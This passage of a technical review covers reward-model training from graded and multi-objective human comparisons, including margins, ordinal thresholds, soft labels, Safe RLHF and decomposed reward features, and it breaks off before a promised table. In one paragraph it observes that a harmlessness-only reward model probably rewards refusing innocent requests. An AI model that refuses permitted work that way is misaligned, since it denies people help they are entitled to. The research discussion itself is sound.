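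The three losses also lead to different scores when annotators disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A, 20% prefer B, and all of them use the same strength label. Plain Bradley-Terry training gives a score gap of 1.39. The margin loss gives 2.15 if the label is "slightly better" and 4.10 if it is "significantly better", while the soft-label loss gives 0.62 and 1.21. The scaled loss gives 1.39 in both cases, because giving every comparison the same weight leaves the proportions unchanged. The weights matter when the two sides differ in strength. If half the annotators find A significantly better (weight 3) and half find B slightly better (weight 1), A ends up 1.10 points ahead.

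Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these margins by intuition. Without a theory of how annotators choose labels, developers can't derive whether "significantly better" should have a margin of 3 or 5, and they have to retune the margins whenever the scale changes.

### A margin for direct preference optimisation

DPO can use a margin too. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from the gap between the rewards that the policy implies:

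$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \alpha\log(s_w - s_l)\Big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implied reward, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are scores that people or a classifier gave to the two responses, and $\alpha$ scales the offset. The loss is ordinary DPO when $\alpha = 0$. With $\alpha = 1$, responses that differ by 6 points on a seven-point scale get an offset of 1.79, and responses that differ by 1 point get none. A difference below 1 makes the offset negative, so the loss pushes the two implied rewards apart less than DPO does.

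Amini and colleagues tested the offset on small models. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using many values of $\beta$, and plotted positive sentiment against KL divergence from the reference model. Models trained with the offset made up the whole Pareto front with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs and two-thirds of it with 7,500. In a second task, they trained GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, to continue prompts without toxic language. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while DPO with the offset cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did almost as well without the offset.

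A classifier supplied the scores in the first two tasks. The third task, summarising Reddit posts, used human ratings. GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to the DPO model's in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of cases at five sampling temperatures. Each figure is based on 100 posts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

Amini and colleagues also show that a margin has a probabilistic meaning. If Bradley-Terry is read as a model of an annotator's noisy impressions, $\sigma(\Delta - m)$ is the probability that the chosen response seems better by more than $m$. The margin loss therefore treats the label as meaning "better by at least $m$". That suits "significantly better", the top of the scale, but "slightly better" also implies an upper limit on the difference.

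### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues set both limits with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Take a scale that runs from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (significantly better), and let $\Delta$ be the first response's score minus the second's. Six thresholds cut the line of possible differences into seven intervals, one for each level. The annotator's noisy impression of the difference falls into one of the intervals, and the annotator reports that level. If level $z$ lies between thresholds $a$ and $b$, its probability is

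$$P(z \mid \Delta) = \sigma(b - \Delta) - \sigma(a - \Delta)$$

The bottom interval starts at minus infinity and the top one ends at infinity. With made-up thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, a difference of 1 gives these probabilities:

| Level | Interval | Probability | Push on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | above 3 | 11.9% | +0.88 |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% | +0.50 |
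| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 0 |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | −0.44 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% | −0.74 |
| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% | −0.91 |
| Significantly worse | below −3 | 1.8% | −0.98 |

Training minimises the negative log probability of the level the annotator chose. The last column shows how this changes the reward difference. A label of "slightly better" leaves a difference of 1 unchanged, since it lies in the middle of the interval, but would reduce a difference of 4. For "significantly better", the loss is identical to a margin loss with $m = 3$, but the developer no longer has to choose the 3 because training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. Each threshold equals the one below it plus the exponential of a free parameter, which keeps the thresholds in order because an exponential is always positive.

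The all-threshold loss is an alternative that needs no probability for each level. It adds up a penalty for every threshold:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \sum_{\zeta \text{ below level } z} -\log\sigma(\Delta - \zeta) \;+ \sum_{\zeta \text{ above level } z} -\log\sigma(\zeta - \Delta)$$

A reward difference that is three levels too low is on the wrong side of three thresholds, so it is penalised more than one that is a single level too low. The formula printed in *Beyond Binary Preferences* appears to contain an indexing error that makes "slightly better" equivalent to "about equal". If the code contains the same error, it may have worsened the method's results.

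If every training pair already lies inside the correct interval, scaling up all scores and thresholds together keeps lowering both losses towards zero, so no finite solution is best. In the example, "slightly better" has a probability of 24.5%. If all scores and thresholds double, the difference becomes 2, the interval runs from 1 to 3, and the probability rises to 46%. If they grow tenfold, it rises to 98.7%. Pairs in the wrong interval counteract this growth, because their loss rises with the scale. Even so, the thresholds kept growing throughout training on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds, which also limits the scores, so the final size of the scores depends partly on a penalty that the developer chooses.

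If swapping the two responses only reverses the label, the thresholds are symmetric, with each negative threshold mirroring a positive one. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that people may endorse more cautiously than they criticise, which would make the thresholds asymmetric. But "A is much worse than B" and "B is much better than A" are the same judgement, so such caution affects both sides of the scale equally if developers shuffle the order of responses. An asymmetry would then more likely reflect a bias towards the response shown first or second. Reward models with symmetric thresholds scored higher on RewardBench than those with asymmetric ones in five of six settings.

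### How well learned thresholds perform

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose annotators graded pairs on the scale from −3 to 3. These are the average RewardBench scores, with the likelihood loss and symmetric thresholds in the last column:

| Dataset and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
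| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral-7B | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr-7B | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.749 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr-7B | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.764 |

Learned thresholds scored highest in three of the six rows and had the highest average, 0.785 compared with 0.768 for the scaled loss. On RM-Bench they scored highest in four of the six settings, but they beat the margin loss by only about 1 point on average.

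The researchers used a single random seed, so differences of this size could be due to chance. To test robustness, they retrained the Llama model on HelpSteer2 after randomly shifting some of the labels up or down by one level. The RewardBench score fell from 0.843 to 0.808 with 75% of the labels shifted, then rose to 0.846 with all of them shifted. More noise should not improve the score, so a difference of about 4 points, which is also the gap between the margin loss and learned thresholds in the first row, may mean little.

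The same test suggests that RewardBench is a poor measure of what strength labels add, because it checks only whether a model scores the better response higher. Moving a label by one level never turns a preference for A into a preference for B, so a model can still learn which response is better from the shifted labels, even if it learns badly how much better it is.

Afsharrad and colleagues also counted the Llama model's errors on RewardBench, finding 433 with plain Bradley-Terry and 282 with learned thresholds. (Out of 2,985 pairs, 282 errors would mean an accuracy of 90.6%, well above the 0.843 in the table. RewardBench averages categories rather than pairs, which may explain part of the difference.) When the models scored the wrong response higher, the mean gap was 3.83 points with plain Bradley-Terry and 0.50 with learned thresholds. The researchers interpret this 87% reduction as a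 sign of better calibration. But the penalty on the thresholds keeps all the scores small, while plain Bradley-Terry has no such limit, so some of the reduction may come from the change of scale. Dividing each model's errors by its typical score gap would make the comparison fairer.

A more direct test is whether the model predicts the level the annotator chose. The main text gives an accuracy of about 55% on validation data and 29.7% on a test set. According to the appendix, the first figure comes from HelpSteer3 and the second from the 448 test pairs of HelpSteer2, so they describe different models. On HelpSteer2, the model predicted 60.2% of the training labels exactly, about twice its test accuracy, which suggests overfitting. Its prediction was within one level of the annotator's choice on 72.5% of the test pairs.

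To test whether thresholds must be part of training, the researchers also fitted them to models already trained with the three older losses. The best of these predicted 16.1% of the test labels exactly, hardly more than the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven levels. Overfitting may partly explain this poor result, because the researchers fitted the thresholds using score differences on pairs from the models' training data.

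### Strength labels as probabilities

Soft labels have a theoretical defence if their numbers mean what they appear to mean. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat each label as a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for "slightly better", and make one assumption:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Under marginal unbiasedness, individual annotators may rate the strength of a preference too high or too low, but their average rating must equal the probability that a person prefers the first response. Plain comparisons meet this condition automatically because each is scored one or zero, so their average is the share that the first response wins.

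The soft-label loss is linear in $Z$, so its expected value depends only on the average of $Z$. With unlimited data, any set of labels that satisfies the assumption leads to the same reward model. Finer labels help when data are limited because they are less noisy. Randomly converting a label of 0.7 into a win 70% of the time and a loss otherwise would add noise and no information. When the true probability is 0.7, a plain win-or-loss label has a variance of 0.21. If annotators can choose from 0, 0.5 and 1 and use the two nearest values, the variance is 0.06. Adding 0.2 and 0.8 to the choices reduces it to 0.02.

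Liu, Pan and colleagues express this benefit through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. This measure appears in upper bounds on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. They prove that finer labels never give a higher complexity than the coarser labels one could derive from them by such coin tosses. The same result holds for DPO. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and a smaller upper bound on error need not make any particular model better.

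Their experiments used simulated annotators. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a probability for each pair in a public dataset, and the researchers drew labels from it with two, three or five levels. They then trained two small models, five times for each type of label:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench accuracy | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
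| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were below 1 point. The simulated labels satisfy marginal unbiasedness by construction, so the experiments measure the effect of finer labels only when this assumption holds. The large reward model also ranked first on RewardBench at the time, and finer labels give the small models more information about its judgements. Labels from ordinary annotators may therefore bring a smaller gain.

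### When annotators use "slightly" differently

Real annotators may violate the assumption, for example by being too cautious. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A. If half of the annotators choose a label worth 0.7 where the guidelines call for 0.9, the average falls to 0.8 and the fitted score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.39. More labels from the same annotators won't correct this error. Even if the other half chose the maximum label, worth 1, the average would reach only 0.85.

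A more basic difficulty is that the strength of a preference is different from the probability that people share it. If two summaries are identical except for a spelling mistake, nearly everyone would call the correct one "slightly better". The average label is then about 0.7, although the probability that an annotator prefers the correct summary is close to 1. To satisfy marginal unbiasedness, annotators would have to use "slightly better" to mean that about 70% of people would agree with them. Liu, Pan and colleagues therefore recommend that annotation guidelines attach a percentage to each label. Simulated labels can't show whether annotators can estimate such percentages.

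Learned thresholds are better at handling a habit that all annotators share. If everyone is cautious, the interval for "slightly better" widens and the scores need not change. But Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set of thresholds for all annotators, so their method treats a strict annotator's "better" the same as a lenient one's. Their random shifts don't test this, because each label is as likely to move up as down. A developer who knows which annotator supplied each label could fit separate thresholds for each person, but this would add parameters and leave fewer labels per threshold.

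### Ties

Plain Bradley-Terry has no outcome for two equally good responses, so developers often discard such pairs. With soft labels, a tie is labelled $Z = 0.5$, and its loss pulls the two scores together. Liu, Pan and colleagues trained reward models on 32,768 pairs with different shares of ties. Replacing a quarter of the ordinary comparisons with ties raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 92.2% to 93.4% for the Llama model and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. On RewardBench, Gemma gained 1.7 points when a quarter of the pairs were ties but lost about half a point when half were, and Llama's accuracy hardly changed when a quarter were.

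Ties had a much larger effect on overconfidence. The researchers compared each model's predicted probabilities with those of the large reward model using cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model is confident and wrong. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. When every pair was a tie, training failed, because a model could then fit the data perfectly by giving all responses the same score.

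Statisticians have long had another way to handle ties. The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 adds a parameter $\lambda \ge 1$ to Bradley-Terry:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + \lambda\, e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

With $\lambda = 2$, two responses with equal scores each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. Liu, Pan and colleagues consider this model unsuitable for reward modelling because developers would have to tune $\lambda$, and a five-level scale would need more such parameters. The formula above equals $\sigma(\Delta - \log\lambda)$, so Rao-Kupper is ordinal regression with three levels and thresholds at $\pm\log\lambda$. This largely answers the objection, because training can learn from the data both these thresholds and any others that a finer scale needs.

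### Ordered levels for single responses

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces, assigns ordered levels to single responses rather than to pairs. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and the system takes the probabilities that it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word. Rescaled to add up to 1, they form a distribution over nine quality levels. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a level drawn from its distribution is higher:

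$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x, y_1) \sum_{t<s} p(t \mid x, y_2)$$

If the first response is equally likely to be at level 6 or 7, and the second at level 5 or 6, the first wins with probability 0.75. A tie, which has probability 0.25 here, doesn't count as a win. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices, so it needs only comparisons without strength labels. Each response's final score is its average level, which is 6.5 for the first and 5.5 for the second.

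The distribution can show how uncertain a score is, and it can have two peaks where annotators disagree. But comparisons don't measure the distance between levels, because the win probability depends only on the levels' order. The average, however, counts the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. Moving probability to a higher level never reduces a chosen response's chance of winning, so training on clear wins pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1.

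To tie the levels to quality, the researchers add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses and train the model to place these responses in the ranges 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. For general topics, an AI model supplied these coarse ratings, with simple manual corrections. Adding them reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%.

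Replacing the new loss with plain Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The new loss had almost no advantage over a Bradley-Terry loss with a margin. In a role-playing test with a smaller model, plain Bradley-Terry scored 63.5 overall, Bradley-Terry with a margin scored 64.2, and the ordinal model scored 64.3. Adding the quality labels raised the ordinal model's score to 65.4.

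### The spacing between levels

Ordinal regression estimates the distance between levels from how often annotators use each label. In the earlier example with a score difference of 1, 12% of annotators choose "significantly better", 38% choose at least "better" and 62% choose at least "slightly better". The log-odds are −2, −0.5 and 0.5, and each equals the score difference minus a threshold. The threshold for "better" is therefore 1 point above the one for "slightly better", and the threshold for "significantly better" is another 1.5 points higher. This calculation assumes logistic noise. If the noise were assumed to be normally distributed, the same answers would make the second step 1.39 times the first instead of 1.5 times. Llama 2's margins of 1, 2 and 3 make the two steps equal regardless of the data. Unless annotators answer in a unit such as money, they give only an ordered category,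 and the model has to infer the spacing.

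## How can separate objectives be learned from comparisons?

A multi-objective reward model needs a score for each objective, while strength labels only make the gaps in a single score more meaningful. To get separate scores, developers can ask annotators to compare the same two responses once per objective. Each answer is then about a known objective, but annotators have to ignore everything else they think about the responses. Developers can instead keep collecting overall comparisons, which require nothing new from annotators, and try to infer which qualities influenced the choices and by how much.

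### One comparison per objective

Fitting one Bradley-Terry model per objective requires a set of comparisons for each objective. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) describe this design for any number of objectives in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. A response may win in one set and lose in another, as A and B do in the wasp example, and neither result counts as noise.

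*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. The annotators then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Early discussions suggested that annotators might find it hard to judge the two qualities separately, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers.

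Each prompt had three to six responses, giving 3 to 15 pairs. The annotation method came from *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset. Its larger version has 361,903 pairs, with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters. The reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, and gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Let $y_+$ be the more harmful response of a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The loss for the cost model $C$ is

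$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_+) - C(x,y_-)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_+\,C(x,y_+)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_-\,C(x,y_-)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with the more harmful response as the winner. The other two treat each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. An unsafe response should score above it and a safe one below it. If the cost model gives the two responses costs of 2 and 1, the loss depends on the labels as follows:

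| Safety labels | Comparison term | Label terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Only the more harmful one unsafe | 0.31 | 1.44 | 1.75 |
| Both safe | 0.31 | 3.44 | 3.75 |

The comparison term depends only on the difference between the two responses' costs, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. The safety labels set the zero point, which later training needs to limit harm. Comparisons alone can't set it, because the preferred response in a pair may still be dangerous. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of similar datasets, reports that 45% of the preferred responses in BeaverTails were harmful.

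The reward model correctly ranked 74.0% of held-out pairs from all three rounds of data collection, and the cost model 70.4%. The cost model also correctly classified 85.8% of responses as safe or unsafe. To test whether the safety labels alone would have been enough, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier. The resulting policy improved much less on harmlessness, which suggests that the comparisons added useful information about degrees of harm.

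### What the separation changed

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human evaluators also preferred the final model, Beaver-v3, to Alpaca-7B on both objectives. Its lead in Elo rating, a scale from chess, corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

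These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new prompts. To study the effect of separating the objectives, the researchers had annotators give only an overall preference on the first-round responses. Annotators agreed with each other on 61.7% of these judgements, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when they judged the two separately. In quality checks, their agreement with the researchers fell from at least 90% to below 80%. This is consistent with annotators weighing the two objectives differently when they have to combine them.

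However, the advantage may not be general. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as Dai and colleagues found for overall preferences. The prompts and annotators differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that separate questions don't guarantee high agreement.

A policy trained on the overall preferences became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF used separate judgements and also a training method that adjusts the weight on harm as the policy changes. Part of its advantage came from the training method, because none of the seven fixed weights the researchers tried matched the full method, even with the same models trained on separate judgements. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a later dataset, also reports better results from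 separate preferences, but its comparison changed the training method too, using Safe RLHF for separate preferences and ordinary RLHF for single ones.

Separate judgements of each objective let a developer change the trade-off between them without collecting new data. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a simple baseline that chooses the more helpful response if both are safe and the more harmless one otherwise. Overall preferences don't contain the information needed to apply such a rule afterwards.

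### Two sets of comparisons in one score

A developer can have annotators judge objectives separately without training a separate model for each. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons and pooled them. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

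| Stage of collection | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial models | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses, picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated weekly | 22,000 | none |

In both tasks, crowdworkers could also indicate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight.

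A reward model trained mainly on comparisons for one objective, helpfulness or harmlessness, performed much worse than chance on the other. A helpfulness model probably rewards a full answer to a harmful request, and a harmlessness model probably rewards a refusal even when the request is innocent. Training on both sets of comparisons removed most of the problem. The combined model learned to give high scores to helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models did better on both objectives and were less sensitive to the ratio of the two sets.

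Pooling can work because the prompt usually indicates which objective matters. It works less well for a prompt that could belong to either set. In the first two stages, Anthropic collected 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Suppose a prompt is equally typical of both sets, and response A always wins on helpfulness while response B always wins on harmlessness. The pooled Bradley-Terry score would put A ahead by $\log(96/44) = 0.78$ only because there were more helpfulness comparisons. With equal numbers, A and B would tie.

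The pooled score also can't show separately how helpful and how harmless a response is. Since crowdworkers judged each pair on only one objective, the data don't show how often the objectives conflict within a pair. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers chose the more harmful response and the conversation continued from it, so conversations tended to become more harmful. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have people choose the better response.

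### Inferring weights from overall comparisons

Developers who have only overall comparisons need an assumption about how annotators combine several qualities. The simplest is that the overall score is a weighted sum of $K$ attributes. Let $a_i(x,y)$ be the score of a response on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ the attribute's weight. Putting the sum into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,d_i\Big), \qquad d_i = a_i(x,y_1) - a_i(x,y_2)$$

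If the attribute scores are known, the weights can be fitted by logistic regression on the attribute differences. Robotics researchers have long used this approach. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) fitted each user's weights on hand-coded features of a car's trajectory, then added a feature that a neural network learned from the same comparisons. The added feature improved predictions of users' choices.

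Not every comparison helps to find the weights. If annotators make no errors, each answer only tells the developer that the weighted sum of the differences is positive or negative. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes this as cutting away the part of the space of possible weights that doesn't fit the answer. Take the wasp responses again, with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness of 9 and 2 for A, 5 and 8 for B, and 4 and 6 for C. Add a response D, which suggests setting fire to the nest and scores 3 and 1. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness, with neither below zero:

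| Pair | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in harmlessness | First response wins if | Annotator's choice | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | +6 | +1 | always | A | nothing |
| B and C | +1 | +2 | always | B | nothing |
| A and B | +4 | −6 | $w > 0.60$ | B | $w < 0.60$ |
| A and C | +5 | −4 | $w > 0.44$ | A | $w > 0.44$ |

A beats D on both attributes, and B beats C on both, so everyone prefers A to D and B to C whatever their weights. Even a thousand such pairs alone would not narrow $w$, which could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. The two pairs in which the attributes conflict narrow it to between 0.44 and 0.60. To narrow it further, the developer needs another conflicting pair whose threshold lies inside that range.

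Because real annotators make errors, the other pairs also give a little information about the weights. How often people choose D over A depends on the weighted gap between A and D, and therefore on the weights. Suppose both weights are 0.5 in Bradley-Terry units and the developer knows that they add up to 1. One comparison of A with B, or of A with C, then gives about 27 times as much Fisher information about $w$ as one of A with D, and about 130 times as much as one of B with C.

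Developers can also ask people to compare two examples both overall and on individual features, as in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024). Training minimises a mixture of the losses for both kinds of answer, so the overall choices help to determine how much weight each feature gets.

In all of these cases, someone has to know what the attributes are. Oprea and Bâra chose four that a computer can measure (response length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt) and added them to text-based reward models trained on Anthropic's public comparisons. They measured performance with ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of chosen from rejected responses. The models stayed below 0.74 on text alone, and the best reached 0.84 with the features. Individual features had weak effects and mattered mostly in combination. The features have clear names but are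 only rough substitutes for helpfulness or safety. A refusal, for instance, may be harmless or useless.

### Decomposed Reward Models

If nobody names the attributes, the developer has to find them as well. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for them in the internal features of a language model or reward model. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a long list of features, $\phi(x,y)$, by one list of weights. For each of 550,000 pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, the researchers subtracted the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one:

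$$z = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences $z$ vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction $v_i$ becomes a small reward model that scores a response as $v_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$. A model with 2 billion parameters gives 2,048 directions, of which the researchers used the first 100.

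To fit these directions to a new user, they take a few of the user's comparisons and calculate the average Bradley-Terry loss $L_i$ of each direction on them. The weight of direction $i$ is

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

so directions that predict the user's choices better count for more.

The annotators' choices have little influence on the directions. PCA uses the products of $z$ with itself, which stay the same if the chosen and rejected responses swap places. The choices affect only the average of $z$, which the researchers subtract before the analysis. PCA therefore finds the ways in which responses differ most, whether or not people care about them. Preferences enter through the user's comparisons, and through the features if these come from a reward model.

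Luo and colleagues argue that preference training and PCA should find similar directions, but their derivation does not specify the sign of one constant. The constant is $-1/4$, and with that value their equation's only solution is a weight of zero on every feature. They do say that the link is only approximate, and the case for the method rests on its results rather than on this derivation.

They tested it on RewardBench and on the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) test set, from which they took five categories including humour, storytelling and scientific rigour. The method received 15 example comparisons per category on RewardBench and 5 on RPR. One baseline was an ordinary reward model with a single output. Others used 100 random directions and adapted to the same examples:

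| Test set and base model | Single output | Random directions, uniform | Random directions, Gaussian | PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma 2B | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| RPR, Llama 3 8B | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| RewardBench, Llama 3 8B | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |

PCA had the highest accuracy in every row. But unlike PCA, the single-output model got no examples from the category. With Gemma, random directions that got these examples also outperformed the single-output model. On RewardBench, uniform and Gaussian random directions each achieved about two-thirds of PCA's improvement. On RPR, the uniform ones achieved 72% of it and the Gaussian ones 31%. Much of the gain with Gemma therefore came from adapting to the examples, not from the choice of directions. With Llama, random directions did worse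 than the single-output model in three of four cases, so the PCA directions mattered more.

When an ordinary chat model supplies the features, the gains are less impressive than the paper's text suggests. Luo and colleagues write that their method improves on the single-output model by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but their table shows gains of 9.4% and 6.7% for the same comparison. The figures in the text match the comparison with random directions.

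### Reward features learned from many users

Pooled overall comparisons determine only one score per response. Under the weighted-sum model, people choose by the total, and many different sets of attributes add up to the same total. PCA avoids this problem by splitting the features according to how much they vary. Using differences between annotators is more direct, because two people who choose differently must weigh some attribute differently.

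Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use these differences in their reward-feature model. Every user $h$ shares the same $d$ learned features and has a personal list of weights $w_h$:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Annotators still make ordinary overall comparisons, but the developer must record which anonymous annotator gave each answer. Training fits the features and all the annotators' weights together with the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the $d$ weights change, which is again logistic regression. For a fixed number of comparisons, the theoretical error bound is lowest when each annotator gives just one, because more answers from the same people can't remove the error due to differences between people. In practice, one answer each would leave little evidence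 about any annotator's own weights.

The main experiments used simulated users. The researchers defined 13 simple features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and each user liked or disliked each one. These users compared the responses in 60,829 examples from UltraFeedback. The model, built on Gemma 1.1 2B, was not given the 13 features. After adapting to ten comparisons each from 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which received the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

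As a further baseline, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled comparisons and then refitted its last layer to each new user. This did no better than the same model without adaptation, which suggests that training on pooled comparisons had discarded qualities on which users disagreed. Luo and colleagues gained a great deal from adapting to only five comparisons, but they used categories such as humour, which are closer to what ordinary reward models already represent than a dislike of adverbs is.

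Simulated users who like or dislike each feature independently are a favourable test for the reward-feature model because they disagree so much. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the simulated users with 8 or 10 public reward models and kept only examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. The reward-feature model matched or beat the baselines in most cases. Neither experiment used individual people's choices.

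### Do the inferred directions match named objectives?

Some of Luo and colleagues' directions seem to match recognisable qualities. With Gemma, one direction picked the preferred response in 96.4% of the humour pairs, compared with 69.0% for the single-output model. The researchers used the test pairs to choose the best of 100 directions, so luck explains part of such results. If 100 models guessed at random on 80 pairs, the best would score about 64% on average. The 96.4% score is far above that, but the difference between 0.735 and 0.733 in overall RewardBench accuracy is too small to be meaningful.

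Some directions matched more than one category. The direction that did best on humour also tied for best on user-friendliness, and another did best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. A direction that scores high on humour might also be measuring something else, such as informality or length, and Luo and colleagues didn't examine the directions by hand to find out what each one represents. PCA also forces the directions to be at right angles to each other, but the qualities that people name need not be.

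Reward features learned from many users have a similar ambiguity. Suppose the true features are helpfulness, $H$, and harmlessness, $S$, and a user gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The same score results from two other features, their sum and their difference:

$$0.7H + 0.3S = 0.5\,(H+S) + 0.2\,(H-S)$$

Every other user's weights can be converted in the same way, so no set of overall comparisons can show which pair of features is the true one. Barreto and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their model worked best with 32 or more learned features although only 13 determined the users' choices. Such a model may predict preferences well, but a developer who wants harmlessness to count for more wouldn't know which weight to change. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for agreed qualities such as safety and factuality, but someone would then again have to define and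 measure those qualities.

### Correlation between attribute judgements

Separating objectives is harder when responses that are good on one tend to be good on the others. Suppose the differences between two responses on two attributes follow a bell-shaped joint distribution with a given correlation. The table shows how often the attributes conflict, and roughly how many more comparisons it takes to estimate each weight equally well when the weights are small:

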